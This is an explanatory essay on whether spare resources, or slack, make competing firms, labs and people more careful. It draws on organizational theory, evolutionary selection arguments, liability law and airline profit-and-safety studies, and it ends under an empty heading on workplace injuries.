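# Slack: Whether Spare Resources Make Competitors More Careful

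## What slack is and what it is said to do

Slack is what an actor has beyond the minimum it needs to survive or keep its place. The actor can be a company, a bank, a laboratory or a single person, and the surplus can be money, time, staff or a head start over rivals. People who write about technology races and the long-term future often claim that competition makes actors less careful by removing their slack, because an actor with nothing to spare cannot take precautions that its rivals skip. On this view, restoring the slack makes actors careful again.

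Care means costly action that lowers the chance or size of a harm, such as testing a product, maintaining a machine, delaying a launch or deciding not to launch. The definition includes cost because a firm needs no slack to take a precaution that pays for itself straight away. Even a firm under heavy competitive pressure, which would lose income, position or its existence if it fell short of its rivals, has good reason to take such a precaution.

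The second step does not follow from the first. Even if firms cut maintenance when their margins shrink, their owners may put the money somewhere else once margins recover, such as into dividends or overtaking a rival. The first step is not obviously true either. Competition can push firms towards care when customers can see how safe a product is and choose on that basis. The claim is more plausible for harms that customers cannot see, or that fall on people who never bought anything.

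### Two definitions

The older definition of slack comes from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), in which Richard Cyert and James March treated a firm as a coalition of owners, managers, workers, suppliers and customers who want different things from it. Each of them has to get enough to stay. Organizational slack is the difference between the firm's total resources and the payments it must make to hold the coalition together. Firms rarely pay everyone the minimum, partly because nobody knows exactly what it is. Slack therefore tends to take the form of wages somewhat higher than workers would have accepted, prices lower than customers would have paid, or departments that grow without anyone asking what they earn.

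Cyert and March thought slack was useful, not merely sloppy. It builds up in good years and the firm draws it down in bad ones, which lets the coalition survive a shock that would otherwise break it up. They also thought slack pays for projects nobody would approve in a lean year. Such a project could be a safety test or an executive's pet product.

The other definition is about people at least as much as organizations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defined slack in 2017 as "the absence of binding constraints on behavior". Scott Alexander credits him with the term in *Studies On Slack* (2020), which contrasts slack with total competition. Mowshowitz says a person with slack has a margin for error and can plan for the long term, turn down a bad trade, be honest and do the right thing. He treats slack as a precondition of acting well. That seems too strong, since people with very little to spare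 sometimes take a loss rather than harm somebody. But the reason he gives is more modest and easier to accept: someone with slack can choose what to do because no course of action is forced on her.

A 2026 philosophical refinement keeps Mowshowitz's wording and clarifies what "binding" means. A constraint closes off options, but it does not bind an actor who never wanted them. Anatole France joked that the law, in its majestic equality, forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The law applies to the rich man but does not bind him, because he was going to sleep at home anyway.

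An actor can therefore gain slack without any change in the rules. Someone may remove the constraint, but the actor may also acquire a buffer against it, as the rich man has with his house, or a way around it, such as a trade that pays the rent. For example, a firm may want three more months of testing but have promised a customer delivery in June. The customer might drop the deadline, the firm might have enough cash to pay the late penalty, or another buyer might be happy to wait. Any of these would let the firm keep testing, but only the first changes the deadline.

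Extra resources may add no slack if they don't relieve the tightest constraint. *On slack having room to be excited* applies this to everyday life and advises readers to look for the resource that limits them most, then for the small defaults that use it up, such as leaving on phone notifications that interrupt their attention. Organizations have similar bottlenecks. A laboratory with a billion dollars in the bank but only three people who know how to run a particular test is short of people. Another billion might eventually help it hire more, but probably not by next month.

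Removing a constraint can even reduce people's slack. Mobile phones freed people from waiting at home for important calls, which at first gave them more time. Then employers and friends came to expect an answer at any hour, and people lost that time. Lifting restrictions may therefore not be enough to create slack, because if every competitor gets the same new option, each may have to use it to keep up.

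Slack is hard to measure by counting either resources or rules, because it is an absence of constraint and depends on how the constraints are arranged as well as on how many there are. An actor under a dozen loose constraints can have plenty of slack when an actor under one tight constraint has none.

"The minimum needed to survive or keep its place" combines two minimums, and the difference between them matters a great deal in races. A firm may need 8 to stay in business and 9.8 to stay ahead of its nearest rival. If it earns 10, it has slack of 2 measured against survival and 0.2 measured against first place. Managers who regard second place as failure will sincerely say they have nothing to spare, however rich the firm looks from outside. Whether they are right depends on what they would lose by coming second.

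### Money, profits, time and a lead

Financial slack is spare cash, a steady flow of it, or unused capacity to borrow. Management researchers usually classify it by how easily a firm can get at it. Available slack is uncommitted money, such as cash beyond what the firm needs for upcoming bills. Recoverable slack is spending the firm could cut, such as generous overheads or surplus staff. Potential slack is money the firm could raise by borrowing or selling shares.

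These kinds of slack differ in how easily a firm can spend them on care. A firm can pay for a test out of available slack without anybody giving anything up. To use recoverable slack, it must first take money from some department's budget, and the department will presumably resist. Much of the slack that Cyert and March described is recoverable, so a firm can have a lot of slack by their definition and still have no free money for new proposals. Potential slack depends on other people's consent. If a bank can cancel a credit line at will, the firm can count on the money only as long as the bank agrees.

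Secure profits differ from cash in hand because a firm cannot spend most of their value today. Economists use the term franchise value for the future profits that a firm would lose if it failed or was shut down. Franchise value matters to how careful a firm is because it gives the firm something to lose.

Spare time and capacity are the kind of slack most people know from their own work. In project management, slack is the amount of time a task can slip without delaying later tasks or the end of the project. It lets a team absorb surprises, and it may also have a less obvious benefit. In *Slack gives you space to notice reflect on subtle things*, Raemon describes a winter when his team at Lightcone Infrastructure took on many difficult projects at once. He had been listing the usual problems with having no slack when John Wentworth suggested that he was missing the main point, which was that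 slack gives people room to notice subtle things and think about them. This is an anecdote and a conjecture, but it describes a way that spare time, unlike spare money, could make people more careful, since they can only take precautions against a danger that someone has noticed.

A lead is the front-runner's margin over the next competitor, in time or capability. A front-runner that is six months ahead can in principle spend five of them on testing and still arrive first. A firm in second place, a week behind, cannot do this even if it has more money. A lead is therefore slack for keeping one's place, but not necessarily for surviving, because a small company can be well ahead technically and close to bankruptcy.

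### Slack, waste and freedom

Slack is spare resources that an actor can put to good or bad uses, whereas waste is a use of resources that brings less benefit than the resources are worth. A spare tyre may sit unused in the boot for ten years, but few drivers would call it wasted. A firm's accounts often don't distinguish slack from waste, because an idle engineer and an engineer kept free for emergencies draw the same salary. Whether firms on the whole use slack well is a question for studies of slack and firm performance. The definition has to leave that question open, because otherwise the claim that slack produces care would be true or false by definition.

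Slack is also not quite the same as negative freedom, the philosophers' term for a lack of outside constraints. If someone locks the door of a room, the person inside is unfree to leave, even if she meant to stay. But she has lost little or no slack, since the lock doesn't change what she does. Discussions of freedom also tend to focus on constraints that other people impose, whereas a self-imposed deadline or a bad harvest can use up slack just as thoroughly. A firm that promises to deliver in June has given up slack by choice, and it would be odd to call it unfree.

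### A firm with 2 to spare

Suppose a firm earns 10 a year, needs 8 to survive, and could buy a safety test for 1.5. Its slack is 2, so it can afford the test and have 0.5 left. If a price war cuts its income to 9, its slack falls to 1 and it can no longer afford the test. A loan or the end of the price war would let it afford the test again. So far, this fits the claim that spare resources make competitors more careful.

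A firm that can afford the test may still have no reason to buy it. Suppose the test lowers the chance of an accident from 10% to 2%, and an accident would do damage of 35, of which the firm would pay 5. The other 30 is an externality, meaning harm to others that the firm does not pay for. Counting everybody's losses, the test prevents expected damage of 2.8 (8% of 35), well above its cost of 1.5. But the firm itself saves only 0.4 (8% of 5). Owners who care only about profit will therefore not buy the test, even if the firm's income rises to 100, because neither the cost of the test nor the amount it saves the firm depends on how rich the firm is.

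Either of two changes would make the firm willing to run the test. The managers might count the harm to outsiders for its own sake, in which case 2.8 is the relevant figure and they would run the test if they could afford it. Or the firm might have more to lose. If an accident would also shut it down and destroy future profits worth 20, the test saves it 2 (8% of 25), which is more than the test costs. Secure profits could therefore make a firm more careful even if its managers cared no more about outsiders than before.

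The line between being able to pay for care and being willing to is less sharp than this suggests. Suppose the firm's income drops by 1 in one year out of five. In such a year it earns 9 and survives without the test, but if it has bought the test it is left with 7.5 and fails. The test therefore costs 1.5 and adds a one-in-five chance of ruin, so a manager who wants to prevent accidents might still decline it. With a normal income of 12, the firm would have 9.5 left after the test in a bad year and would survive. More slack thus makes care less risky even for a firm that could already have paid for it. Most real cases are probably like this, with firms becoming gradually more willing to spend as their margins widen. But slack has this effect only if the firm already puts some value on safety.

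### Which evidence bears on what

The example also suggests how to read the evidence, which comes in several quite different forms.

The best way to test the effect of financial slack is to study a firm that receives unexpected money. If it then spends more on safety and fewer people get hurt, its managers probably already wanted to improve safety but lacked the money. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the managers may not have wanted more safety or may have lacked the engineers or time to improve it. We learn less from comparing rich firms with poor ones, since good management could make a firm both profitable and safe.

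The effect of franchise value is hard to isolate because high profits also supply cash, so a firm's ability and willingness to take care tend to rise together. News about the future could separate them. Suppose the government announces that new competitors may enter next year. The firm in the example still earns 10 today and can still afford the test, but if its expected future profits fall from 20 to 5, the test saves it only 0.8 (8% of 10). If the firm becomes careless as soon as it hears the announcement, lack of money cannot be the reason. Banks are a natural place to look for this effect because governments have often changed who may compete with them.

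Scientists, officials and hospital staff mostly want to do their work properly, or at least have little to gain from doing it badly. If they make fewer mistakes when they have more time, that is good evidence that spare time makes people better able to work carefully. It is much weaker evidence that the owners of a company would use spare time the same way.

In formal models of races, by contrast, the modeller assumes a competitor's motives and derives what it would do with a longer lead or a larger budget. This is useful because it can show that the claim about slack fails even under assumptions its defenders accept, but it cannot show that any actual competitor has those motives.

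The remaining evidence is the conduct of actual competitors, including companies that develop AI. When a developer with ample money and a clear lead delays a product to test it, the delay is evidence that its managers are willing to give up at least that much for caution. When a developer in the same position releases without delay, its managers can always reply that the lead was smaller than outsiders believed. That may be true, but unwilling managers would say the same thing, and the managers usually know the most about the lead.

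## How competition uses up slack, and what easing it allows

Competition can make an industry less careful even when nobody decides to be careless. Suppose two firms are identical except that one pays for a safety test its customers cannot see. That firm has higher costs, so it must charge more and lose customers, or earn less and have less to reinvest. Either way it shrinks relative to its rival, and new entrants copy the firm that is growing. After some years most of the industry skips the test, though perhaps no manager changed her mind about whether it was worth doing.

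### Survival of the relatively profitable

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) is the best-known version of this argument in economics. Alchian argued that economists can predict what firms do even when the firms themselves cannot foresee the results of their choices. This is possible because firms that make a profit survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, while those that make losses disappear. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. An economist who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still have traffic.

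Alchian's condition for survival is quite weak. A firm needs some profit, which may be far less than the maximum possible, and it has to do better than its actual rivals, not perfect ones. He compared this to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. An industry made up only of careful firms can therefore last indefinitely. Precautions threaten a firm's survival only when some rival can sell the same thing without taking them.

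He also gave luck a large role in which firms survive. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, and each pair played until the first winner lost his lead, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years of eight-hour days. So a firm may last a century by chance, and a careful firm may survive for a long time in an industry where care is a disadvantage.

The economist Sidney Winter objected that selection needs some way for successful behaviour to persist and spread. If a firm prospers by accident, its rivals may not know what to copy. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) drew on Alchian to argue that conservatism and bureaucracy may persist in profitable firms because they restrain people's biases. If so, some of what looks like slack to an outsider helps the firm survive, and competition won't necessarily remove it.

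How quickly competition eliminates careful firms also matters. Suppose a careful firm grows at 4% a year and a careless one at 5%. If they start at equal size, the careful firm still has 38% of their combined sales after fifty years. Its share takes roughly five hundred years to fall below 1%, and few companies last that long. But if a price war has cut margins to 0.5% of sales, a precaution that costs 1% of sales makes the firm unprofitable at once. The selection argument is therefore much stronger for industries with such thin margins than for those where careful firms only grow slightly more slowly.

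Scott Alexander extended the argument beyond firms in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He argues that whenever competitors can get ahead by giving up something they value, those who give it up prosper and the rest must follow or disappear. Once everyone has done so, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but they have lost what they valued. One of his examples is an island of rats that at first has plenty of food, so the rats have time to make art. As their numbers grow, the rats that give up art to look for food leave more descendants, until no artists remain.

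Alexander then gives four reasons why the world is not already like this. Competitors sometimes have more resources than they can use, as when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor and feeds whatever finds it. Competition also has physical limits, since even a ruthless employer has to let workers sleep. Firms often win by giving customers and workers what they want. And people can coordinate through governments or customs that punish anyone who breaks a rule. Only the first of the four is slack, and it is the least durable, since the animals that find the whale multiply until they have eaten it.

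The need to satisfy customers protects people from some harms, but less reliably from those they can't trace to a product. Alexander describes a coffee plantation that cannot let quality fall far without losing its buyers. But if it discovers a pesticide that raises yields and makes people ill without their knowing why, the same competition pushes it towards using the pesticide.

Some readers thought the essay too gloomy. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, suggests that niceness can win if we assume people are 95% selfish rather than completely selfish. This seems right if they use the other 5% to reward care in others, for example by paying slightly more for a safer product or refusing to work for a reckless employer. It helps much less if careful people absorb the cost themselves, because a firm that keeps losing money will close even if its owner is kind. Another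 reply, *Moloch*, considers whether competitors must do well on one measure or several. A firm that has to succeed on price, reliability and recruitment together can't sacrifice everything to price. This gives safety some protection, but only if safety is one of the measures or closely tied to one.

### Improvements that get worse before they get better

*Studies On Slack* adds a practical reason for easing competition, which is that strict competition can block improvements that take several steps. Alexander imagines a planet of eyeless animals where an eye has three parts that work only together. An animal needs 1% more food for each part it has. An animal with a complete eye would beat all its rivals, but one with a single part is slightly worse off than one with none. If the fittest always survive and the least fit always die, the first part never lasts long enough for the second to appear.

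Biologists call the dip between a good position and a better one a fitness valley. Alchian had described the same difficulty seventy years earlier, using the example of a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can reach the top of the rock it is on by always climbing, but it may have to go down for a while to reach the top of the mound.

Alexander thinks many people and firms are in the grasshopper's position. A scientist whose job is reviewed every year can finish five fashionable papers before the next review, or be halfway through the first stage of something important. An inventor who could build a fusion reactor with $10 million and ten years, but who has only $10, has to find a job right away. Unlike an animal, the inventor can persuade investors to pay now for a share of the later profits. This works when somebody can collect those profits, so investors have little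 reason to finance a precaution whose benefits go to strangers.

Population genetics makes the eyeless-animal story exact. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived the chance that a mutation eventually spreads through a whole population. In the notation of *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance*, with the subscript on N dropped, the chance is

(1 − e^(−2cNsp)) / (1 − e^(−2cNs))

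Here N is the effective population size (roughly, the number of individuals that breed), s is the mutation's effect on fitness, p is the share of gene copies that carry it at the start, and c is the number of copies of each gene in one individual. Most animals have two copies, so c is 2. A new mutation starts as one copy among 2N, so p is 1/(2N).

For a 1% disadvantage, s is −0.01. The population size cancels out of the top line, which is 1 − e^0.02, or about −0.0202. The bottom line is 1 − e^(0.04N). In a population of 50 that is 1 − e^2, or −6.39, and dividing gives 0.0032, a chance of about 0.3%. In a population of 1,000 it is 1 − e^40, or about −240,000,000,000,000,000, and the chance is so small that we can treat it as zero. The same formula gives the chances for harmless and helpful mutations:

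| Effect of one new mutation | Chance of spreading, population of 50 | Chance of spreading, population of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% disadvantage | 0.3% | effectively zero |
| No effect | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1% advantage | 2.3% | 2.0% |

A small population has slack in the sense that chance matters more in it, so a few lucky births can outweigh a harmful mutation's small disadvantage. A population of 1,000 produces twenty times as many mutants as a population of 50, but each harmful mutant is so much less likely to spread through the larger population that harmful mutations still take over far less often there.

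The formula doesn't account for what a mutation might lead to later. The first part of an eye has a 0.3% chance of spreading in the small population, and so does a useless lump that requires just as much food. The population could also easily lose the eye part after gaining it. If mutations that remove it are as common as mutations that create it, each removal is about seven times as likely to spread. Weak selection therefore lets a population become less fit without directing it toward changes that would eventually help. People can look ahead, which gives an organization with slack an advantage over the animals, but it also lets managers justify pet projects as first steps toward something valuable.

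Alexander thinks the best conditions lie somewhere between total competition and none, or perhaps in alternating between the two, but he doesn't claim to know where. Without any competition, a few animals might evolve eyes by chance, but the eyes would never spread.

Strict selection is also less of a barrier than the story suggests. *From Bad to Good*, a 2006 study, followed simulated evolving populations and traced initially harmful mutations that reached at least 95% of the genotypes, checking that each had stayed in the lineage throughout. Harmful mutations reached that level more often than chance alone would predict, based on a rough comparison with Kimura's formula for organisms with one copy of each gene. Many had stopped being harmful on the way, because a later mutation in the same lineage combined well with them. So a few carriers can cross the valley without the whole population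 being at the bottom, if the next step arrives before they die out. The simulated populations had high mutation rates, which makes this easier. The same probably applies to firms. One firm with a patient owner may be enough to develop a better method, which ordinary competition then spreads.

### Why nobody can ease off alone

Slack would help the eyeless species as a whole, but no animal can create it by competing less hard, because that would just leave more food for the others. Alexander illustrates this with a second planet, where a solar flare once an eon kills every animal without a magnetic shield. Animals with a shield need 1% more food. After a thousand generations at a 1% disadvantage, the ratio of shielded to unshielded animals has fallen by a factor of more than 20,000. The next flare kills nearly everything, the few survivors repopulate the planet, and their descendants lose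 their shields again.

Care is usually more like the shield than the eye. A completed eye gives its owner a winning advantage, so competition preserves it. A shield doesn't help its owner until the flare, and by then the unshielded have taken over. A precaution against harm to outsiders is even harder to sustain, because the firm that took it may gain nothing even when the disaster arrives. Temporary slack could let such a precaution appear, but it would tend to vanish once competition tightened. So I think the argument about valleys supports slack as a source of invention much more than as a source of care. The exception is a safety method that is expensive to develop but cheap to use, which is like an eye.

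Alexander's solution is a second level of competition, between groups. The cells in a body could each do better for a while by multiplying without limit, as cancer cells do. They mostly don't, because they share a genome that limits their growth, the immune system kills many of those that escape this limit, and bodies that control cancer leave more descendants. Companies similarly compete with one another while imposing rules on employees, who might otherwise spend their days on office politics. Foxes have no such arrangement, so they breed until they run out of rabbits. For competition between groups to restrain their members, each group needs common rules and some penalty for breaking them. Groups must also differ in their rules, and the better rules must help a group survive or attract imitators.

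To show how badly wrong selection between groups can go, Alexander recalls an experiment in which scientists selected insect populations for staying small. He says the insects became cannibals instead of having fewer young. The experiment appears to be Michael Wade's 1976 study of flour beetles, whose results were more mixed. Some populations became more cannibalistic, but others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Selection between groups therefore produced some real restraint as well as cannibalism, since both kept numbers down.

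The outer level rewards only whatever helps a group beat other groups. Alexander illustrates this with the computer game *Civilization*. If Rome and China share one continent while the Aztecs and Incas share another, Rome and China should make peace, because otherwise they will exhaust each other and fall to an invader from the other continent. Their truce gives both the slack to build stronger empires for the coming war. Similarly, a company has good reason to stop its staff from stealing from it, but competition with other companies gives it no reason to protect the people downstream of its factory. Protecting them requires a rule that binds the companies themselves.

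### Did it happen that way?

Alexander suggests that universities might have arrived at tenure through competition. Universities want to be famous for excellent research, so if secure jobs produce better research than yearly reviews, the universities that grant them should do well and others should copy them. He doesn't claim this will definitely happen, because politics and resistance to change could get in the way.

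The history fits this poorly. Universities date back to the eleventh century and very rarely close, so those with bad rules have had little chance to disappear. In the United States, professors had to fight for tenure. They founded the American Association of University Professors in 1915, after several universities had dismissed people for their opinions, and in 1940 the association and a body representing the colleges agreed on a statement of principles on tenure. That looks more like employees restraining their employers than like universities discovering a better way to organize research. Competition may have helped later, when student numbers grew after the Second World War and universities could cheaply offer job security to scarce staff. But a rule that attracts professors need not improve their work. Parliament ended tenure for new appointments in Britain in 1988, and British universities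 do not seem to have lost their place among the best as a result.

None of this shows that tenure is bad for research, which has to be judged from the evidence on long-term funding. A reader commenting on the essay raised a more basic doubt, that only scientists who already want to do good science would use the extra time for it. A completely selfish scientist would write fashionable papers to keep his job if he had no slack, and would play video games if his job were perfectly secure.

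The example of Japanese cars had a better outcome. According to Alexander, Japan put high tariffs on foreign cars after the war, which gave Toyota and Nissan time to develop better methods. American tariffs were low enough for those companies to compete in the United States once they were ready, and their competition eventually forced American manufacturers to improve. Alexander says this is his own understanding and invites corrections.

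Japan did protect its carmakers, but the protection started earlier and took other forms as well. Ford and General Motors were assembling cars in Japan in the 1920s and dominated the market until a 1936 law favouring Japanese producers drove the two American companies out. After the war the government rationed the foreign currency that importers needed and kept quotas on cars until 1965. Japan abolished its car tariff only in 1978. American tariffs on passenger cars were indeed low, but in 1981 Japan agreed under American pressure to limit its exports.

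It is less clear whether slack produced the better methods. Toyota was protected from American carmakers but had very little to spare. It nearly went bankrupt in 1949, laid off workers after a bitter strike, and recovered with the help of bank loans and American truck orders for the Korean War. Its engineers developed a system that keeps stocks of parts to a minimum, partly because the company could not afford to hold large ones. Toyota also faced plenty of competition at home, where Honda began selling cars in 1963 against the wishes of officials who wanted fewer manufacturers. India protected its car industry too, but the Hindustan Ambassador, based on a British car of the 1950s, stayed in production until 2014 with modest changes.

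The history supports Alexander's claim that an infant industry may need shelter from stronger rivals, but gives much weaker support to the idea that sheltered firms should also be spared other pressures. Toyota had slack because it was protected from foreign competition, but it had hardly any spare cash, and both conditions may have mattered.

His other industrial example is the monopoly laboratory. Bell Labs, which belonged to the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor, and Xerox's research centre developed much of what became the personal computer while Xerox dominated photocopying. Both could afford projects that would not make money for a decade or more. But a list of a monopoly's inventions doesn't show that the industry would have invented less without it. If one company makes ten inventions a year and the ten smaller companies that replace it make two each, the monopoly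 will look more impressive than any of them, even though together they invent twice as much. Alexander also notes that Xerox was not the first to bring the personal computer to market.

### The very long run

Over thousands of years, even a tiny competitive disadvantage can be decisive. Nick Bostrom applied this to humanity's future in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined minds that run on computers and can therefore copy themselves quickly and exactly. Some spend part of their resources on things people value for their own sake, such as play, art and friendship, while others only work and multiply. If these activities don't help the first group compete, the second group will eventually hold nearly all the resources. In a bleaker version, minds hand over one mental function after another to specialized services, until the economy is productive but nobody in it is conscious.

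Bostrom presents these as possibilities rather than forecasts, and they depend on several assumptions. The valued activities must use resources without bringing any competitive advantage. Minds that lack them must appear and reliably pass on their traits. Competition must continue long enough, with no owner or government able to reserve resources for anything else. Bostrom notes that many human pleasures now serve a purpose, since humour and art can show a person's abilities, but he thinks ways of proving ability that use fewer resources could replace them.

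One reply is that a patient competitor can act like the pure worker until the race ends. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that civilizations that want to fill the universe with happiness need to sacrifice little speed in spreading through it, because they can settle first and enjoy themselves later. This weakens the argument against values that can wait. It helps less with values that people have to live by during the race, such as care, because a developer that puts off testing until it has won takes no care while it is competing.

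Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which could be a democracy. It could tax the minds that do nothing but multiply, or subsidize the others. This takes coordination one step beyond Alexander's two levels. Companies with bad rules may fail against companies with better ones, but a singleton has no outside rival to expose its mistakes. It would also face competition from within, since rulers depend on officials and soldiers who have their own ambitions.

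The economist Robin Hanson told a similar story about the present in "This is the Dream Time" (2009). He expects our distant descendants, like our distant ancestors, to live near subsistence in more fragmented societies with slow growth, and to behave in ways that help them survive and reproduce. We live in an exceptional period between the two, in which wealth has grown faster than population. That wealth cushions our mistakes, so we can live long and happily while acting on what Hanson calls "crazy beliefs".

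For the dream time to end as Hanson predicts, economic growth must slow and population must catch up with it. He points to groups such as the Hutterites, an Anabaptist community with large families, which grow much faster than the societies around them. But a group can only keep growing this way if enough of its children stay. A group whose couples have ten children each grows fivefold in a generation if all the children stay, but if 80% leave, two remain for every couple and the group doesn't grow. Hutterite birth rates have also fallen considerably since the 1950s. Over a long enough period, some group might combine high fertility with high loyalty, and one such group would be enough for Hanson's argument. But the group would have to maintain both for many generations while in contact with richer neighbours.

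Hanson also differs from Alexander in seeing slack mainly as room to be wrong without suffering the consequences, rather than as room to develop something better. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written shortly before the essay's fifteenth anniversary, he says he had been too distracted by individual delusions. He had noticed that the modern world has fewer distinct cultures and weaker selection among them, but had missed how fast cultures now change from within. On this view, a rich society can drift a long way in a harmful direction before anything stops it. He adds that he had not thought enough about how painful restoring the selection pressure might be.

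## Spare money and safety in firms

Whether wealth makes people careful or careless is easier to study in firms than in whole cultures, because firms gain and lose money every year and governments record the injuries firms cause. A firm short of money could become less careful in two ways. It may cut safety spending because the benefit comes too late to help it through the year, or it may stop worrying about large accidents because it couldn't pay for the damage anyway.

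### Precautions that pay off too late

Suppose a guard for a machine costs 100 today and saves a factory 40 a year for four years by preventing injuries and stoppages. A firm that can borrow at 8% should buy it, because the savings are then worth 132 today. If lenders think the firm might fail and demand 30%, the same savings are worth only 87, and the firm is better off without the guard. A firm that cannot borrow at all may have to choose between the guard and this month's wages, so safety can get worse even if its managers value it as much as before.

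Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, explain that safety spending is easy to cut partly because companies rarely track it. Much of the cost is staff time for training and inspections, or output lost while a faulty machine is idle. Serious accidents are also rare enough that managers struggle to show investors what the money achieved. But the sums can be large. Patterson-UTI, an American drilling company, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, about 7% of its income.

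### Harm a firm cannot pay for

A person or firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages a court awards against it. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose a precaution costs 3 and cuts from 10% to 5% the chance of an accident that would do harm of 100. The precaution prevents expected harm of 5, so it is worth taking. But a firm with assets of 20 can lose at most 20, so the precaution saves it only 1 (5% of 20). The firm will pay for the precaution only if its assets reach 60, where the saving equals the cost.

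In the earlier example, the firm with 2 to spare paid the same share of the damage however rich it was. Here the law holds the firm responsible for all the damage, so the amount it actually pays rises with what it owns, up to the full 100.

The threshold of 60 assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes an accident. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If the courts regard this precaution as proper care, taking it removes the firm's whole liability instead of halving it, so assets of 30 are enough to make the precaution worthwhile.

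| Firm's assets | Saving from the precaution, strict liability | Saving from the precaution, negligence rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 2 | 4 |
| 60 | 3 | 6 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 200 | 5 | 10 |

Shavell treats care as effort rather than money. If the firm pays the precaution's cost of 3 out of the same assets, the threshold under strict liability falls slightly, to 57, because victims cannot claim money the firm has already spent.

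Most precautions are a matter of degree, and Shavell's model allows for this. If x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident and L the harm, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A firm with assets y, smaller than L, minimises x + p(x)y if its owners care only about average profit, so it takes less care than is best for society. Under strict liability, a firm with very few assets takes no care, but above a certain level of assets, its care rises with its wealth.

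A poor firm also has too little reason to stay out of dangerous business. Without the precaution, the firm with assets of 20 causes expected harm of 10 but expects to pay only 2. It will therefore run a plant that earns 4 before accidents, even though the plant's expected harm exceeds its earnings by 6. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

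Poor firms have little reason to buy liability insurance. If a firm with $30,000 insures against a liability of $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. The government can make insurance compulsory, which works well if the insurer can check how careful its customer is and charge accordingly. If the insurer can't, the customer may become more careless than before, since it no longer risks even its own assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also considers requiring firms to own a minimum amount before they may do something dangerous. This can exclude firms worth allowing in, such as a small chemical plant that might be able to pay for the harm it causes on average but not for the worst accident.

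A loan can give a firm the cash for a machine guard, but it doesn't give the firm more to lose, since the firm owes as much as it has received. A rich company can also deliberately make itself judgment-proof by putting its dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up after their subsidiaries. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in reducing pollution rather than because they produced more. The companies were no poorer after the decision, but they had less to lose from polluting, which is the relevant part of Shavell's argument.

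### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines were an obvious place to look for a link between money and safety because they report their finances and cannot easily hide a crash. Golbe (1986) compared eleven large American airlines over two periods in the 1960s. The more profitable ones had slightly more accidents, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Rose (1991) points out in *Fear of Flying?* that accidents are so rare that a study of eleven airlines could easily miss a real effect.

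Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) in the previous year, so the cost of those accidents could not have reduced the margin. A rise of 7.6 percentage points in the margin, a typical difference between airlines or years in her data, went with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

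The main estimate is not very precise. If profits had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this far from zero about 7% of the time. But the effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. That makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety, unless an airline's management quality rose and fell with its profits.

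Rose found the strongest link among the smaller airlines in her sample and no clear link among the largest, although her accident data could not rule out the same effect for both. She also studied incidents, which are dangerous events that cause no serious injury or damage. When the margin was one percentage point higher, small airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents, but the largest airlines reported more. The incident figures are less reliable than the accident figures, because an airline that takes safety seriously may report more of its incidents.

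Later findings were mixed. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* reports some evidence that profitability and growth in the load factor (the share of seats filled) affect accidents, but found no effect in tests of profitability alone. According to Brigham Young University's news site, Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's profits and its target, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident.

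Madsen's result fits poorly with the idea that more money means more care, since airlines doing very badly financially were also relatively safe. One explanation is that managers are most tempted to make small savings on safety when those savings could decide whether the airline hits its target. An airline far above its target doesn't need the savings, and one far below would miss the target anyway. If so, an airline can be far from bankruptcy and still behave as if it had no slack, because its managers treat the target as the minimum.

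*How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) measured airline quality by lost baggage and late flights, which are much more common than crashes. Both got worse when airlines were in financial distress, but airlines that had entered bankruptcy provided better service than those still trying to avoid it. American bankruptcy law lets an airline keep flying while it suspends payments on many of its debts, so it may have more cash to spend on its passengers than before. Lost luggage is only a rough guide to safety, though, since passengers notice it immediately and may book with another airline next time.

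In 1978 Congress began to let US airlines choose their own routes and fares, and many people feared that price competition would force them to skimp on maintenance. Rose's review found that accident rates kept falling at about the same pace as before. The number of accidents per million flights was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Accidents that began with an equipment failure, which should have become more common if airlines were neglecting their aircraft, fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85.

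Between 1979 and 1986, passengers on new airlines faced a risk of death of about 1 in 870,000 flights, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. The figure for new airlines is based on only three fatal accidents, so it could easily have been much lower or higher. The government deregulated fares, but federal inspectors continued to set minimum standards for maintenance and training. Deregulation therefore shows that fierce price competition can coexist with improving safety when common rules limit how far any airline can cut maintenance and training. We can infer much less about what airlines would have done without the inspectors.

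### Injuries at work

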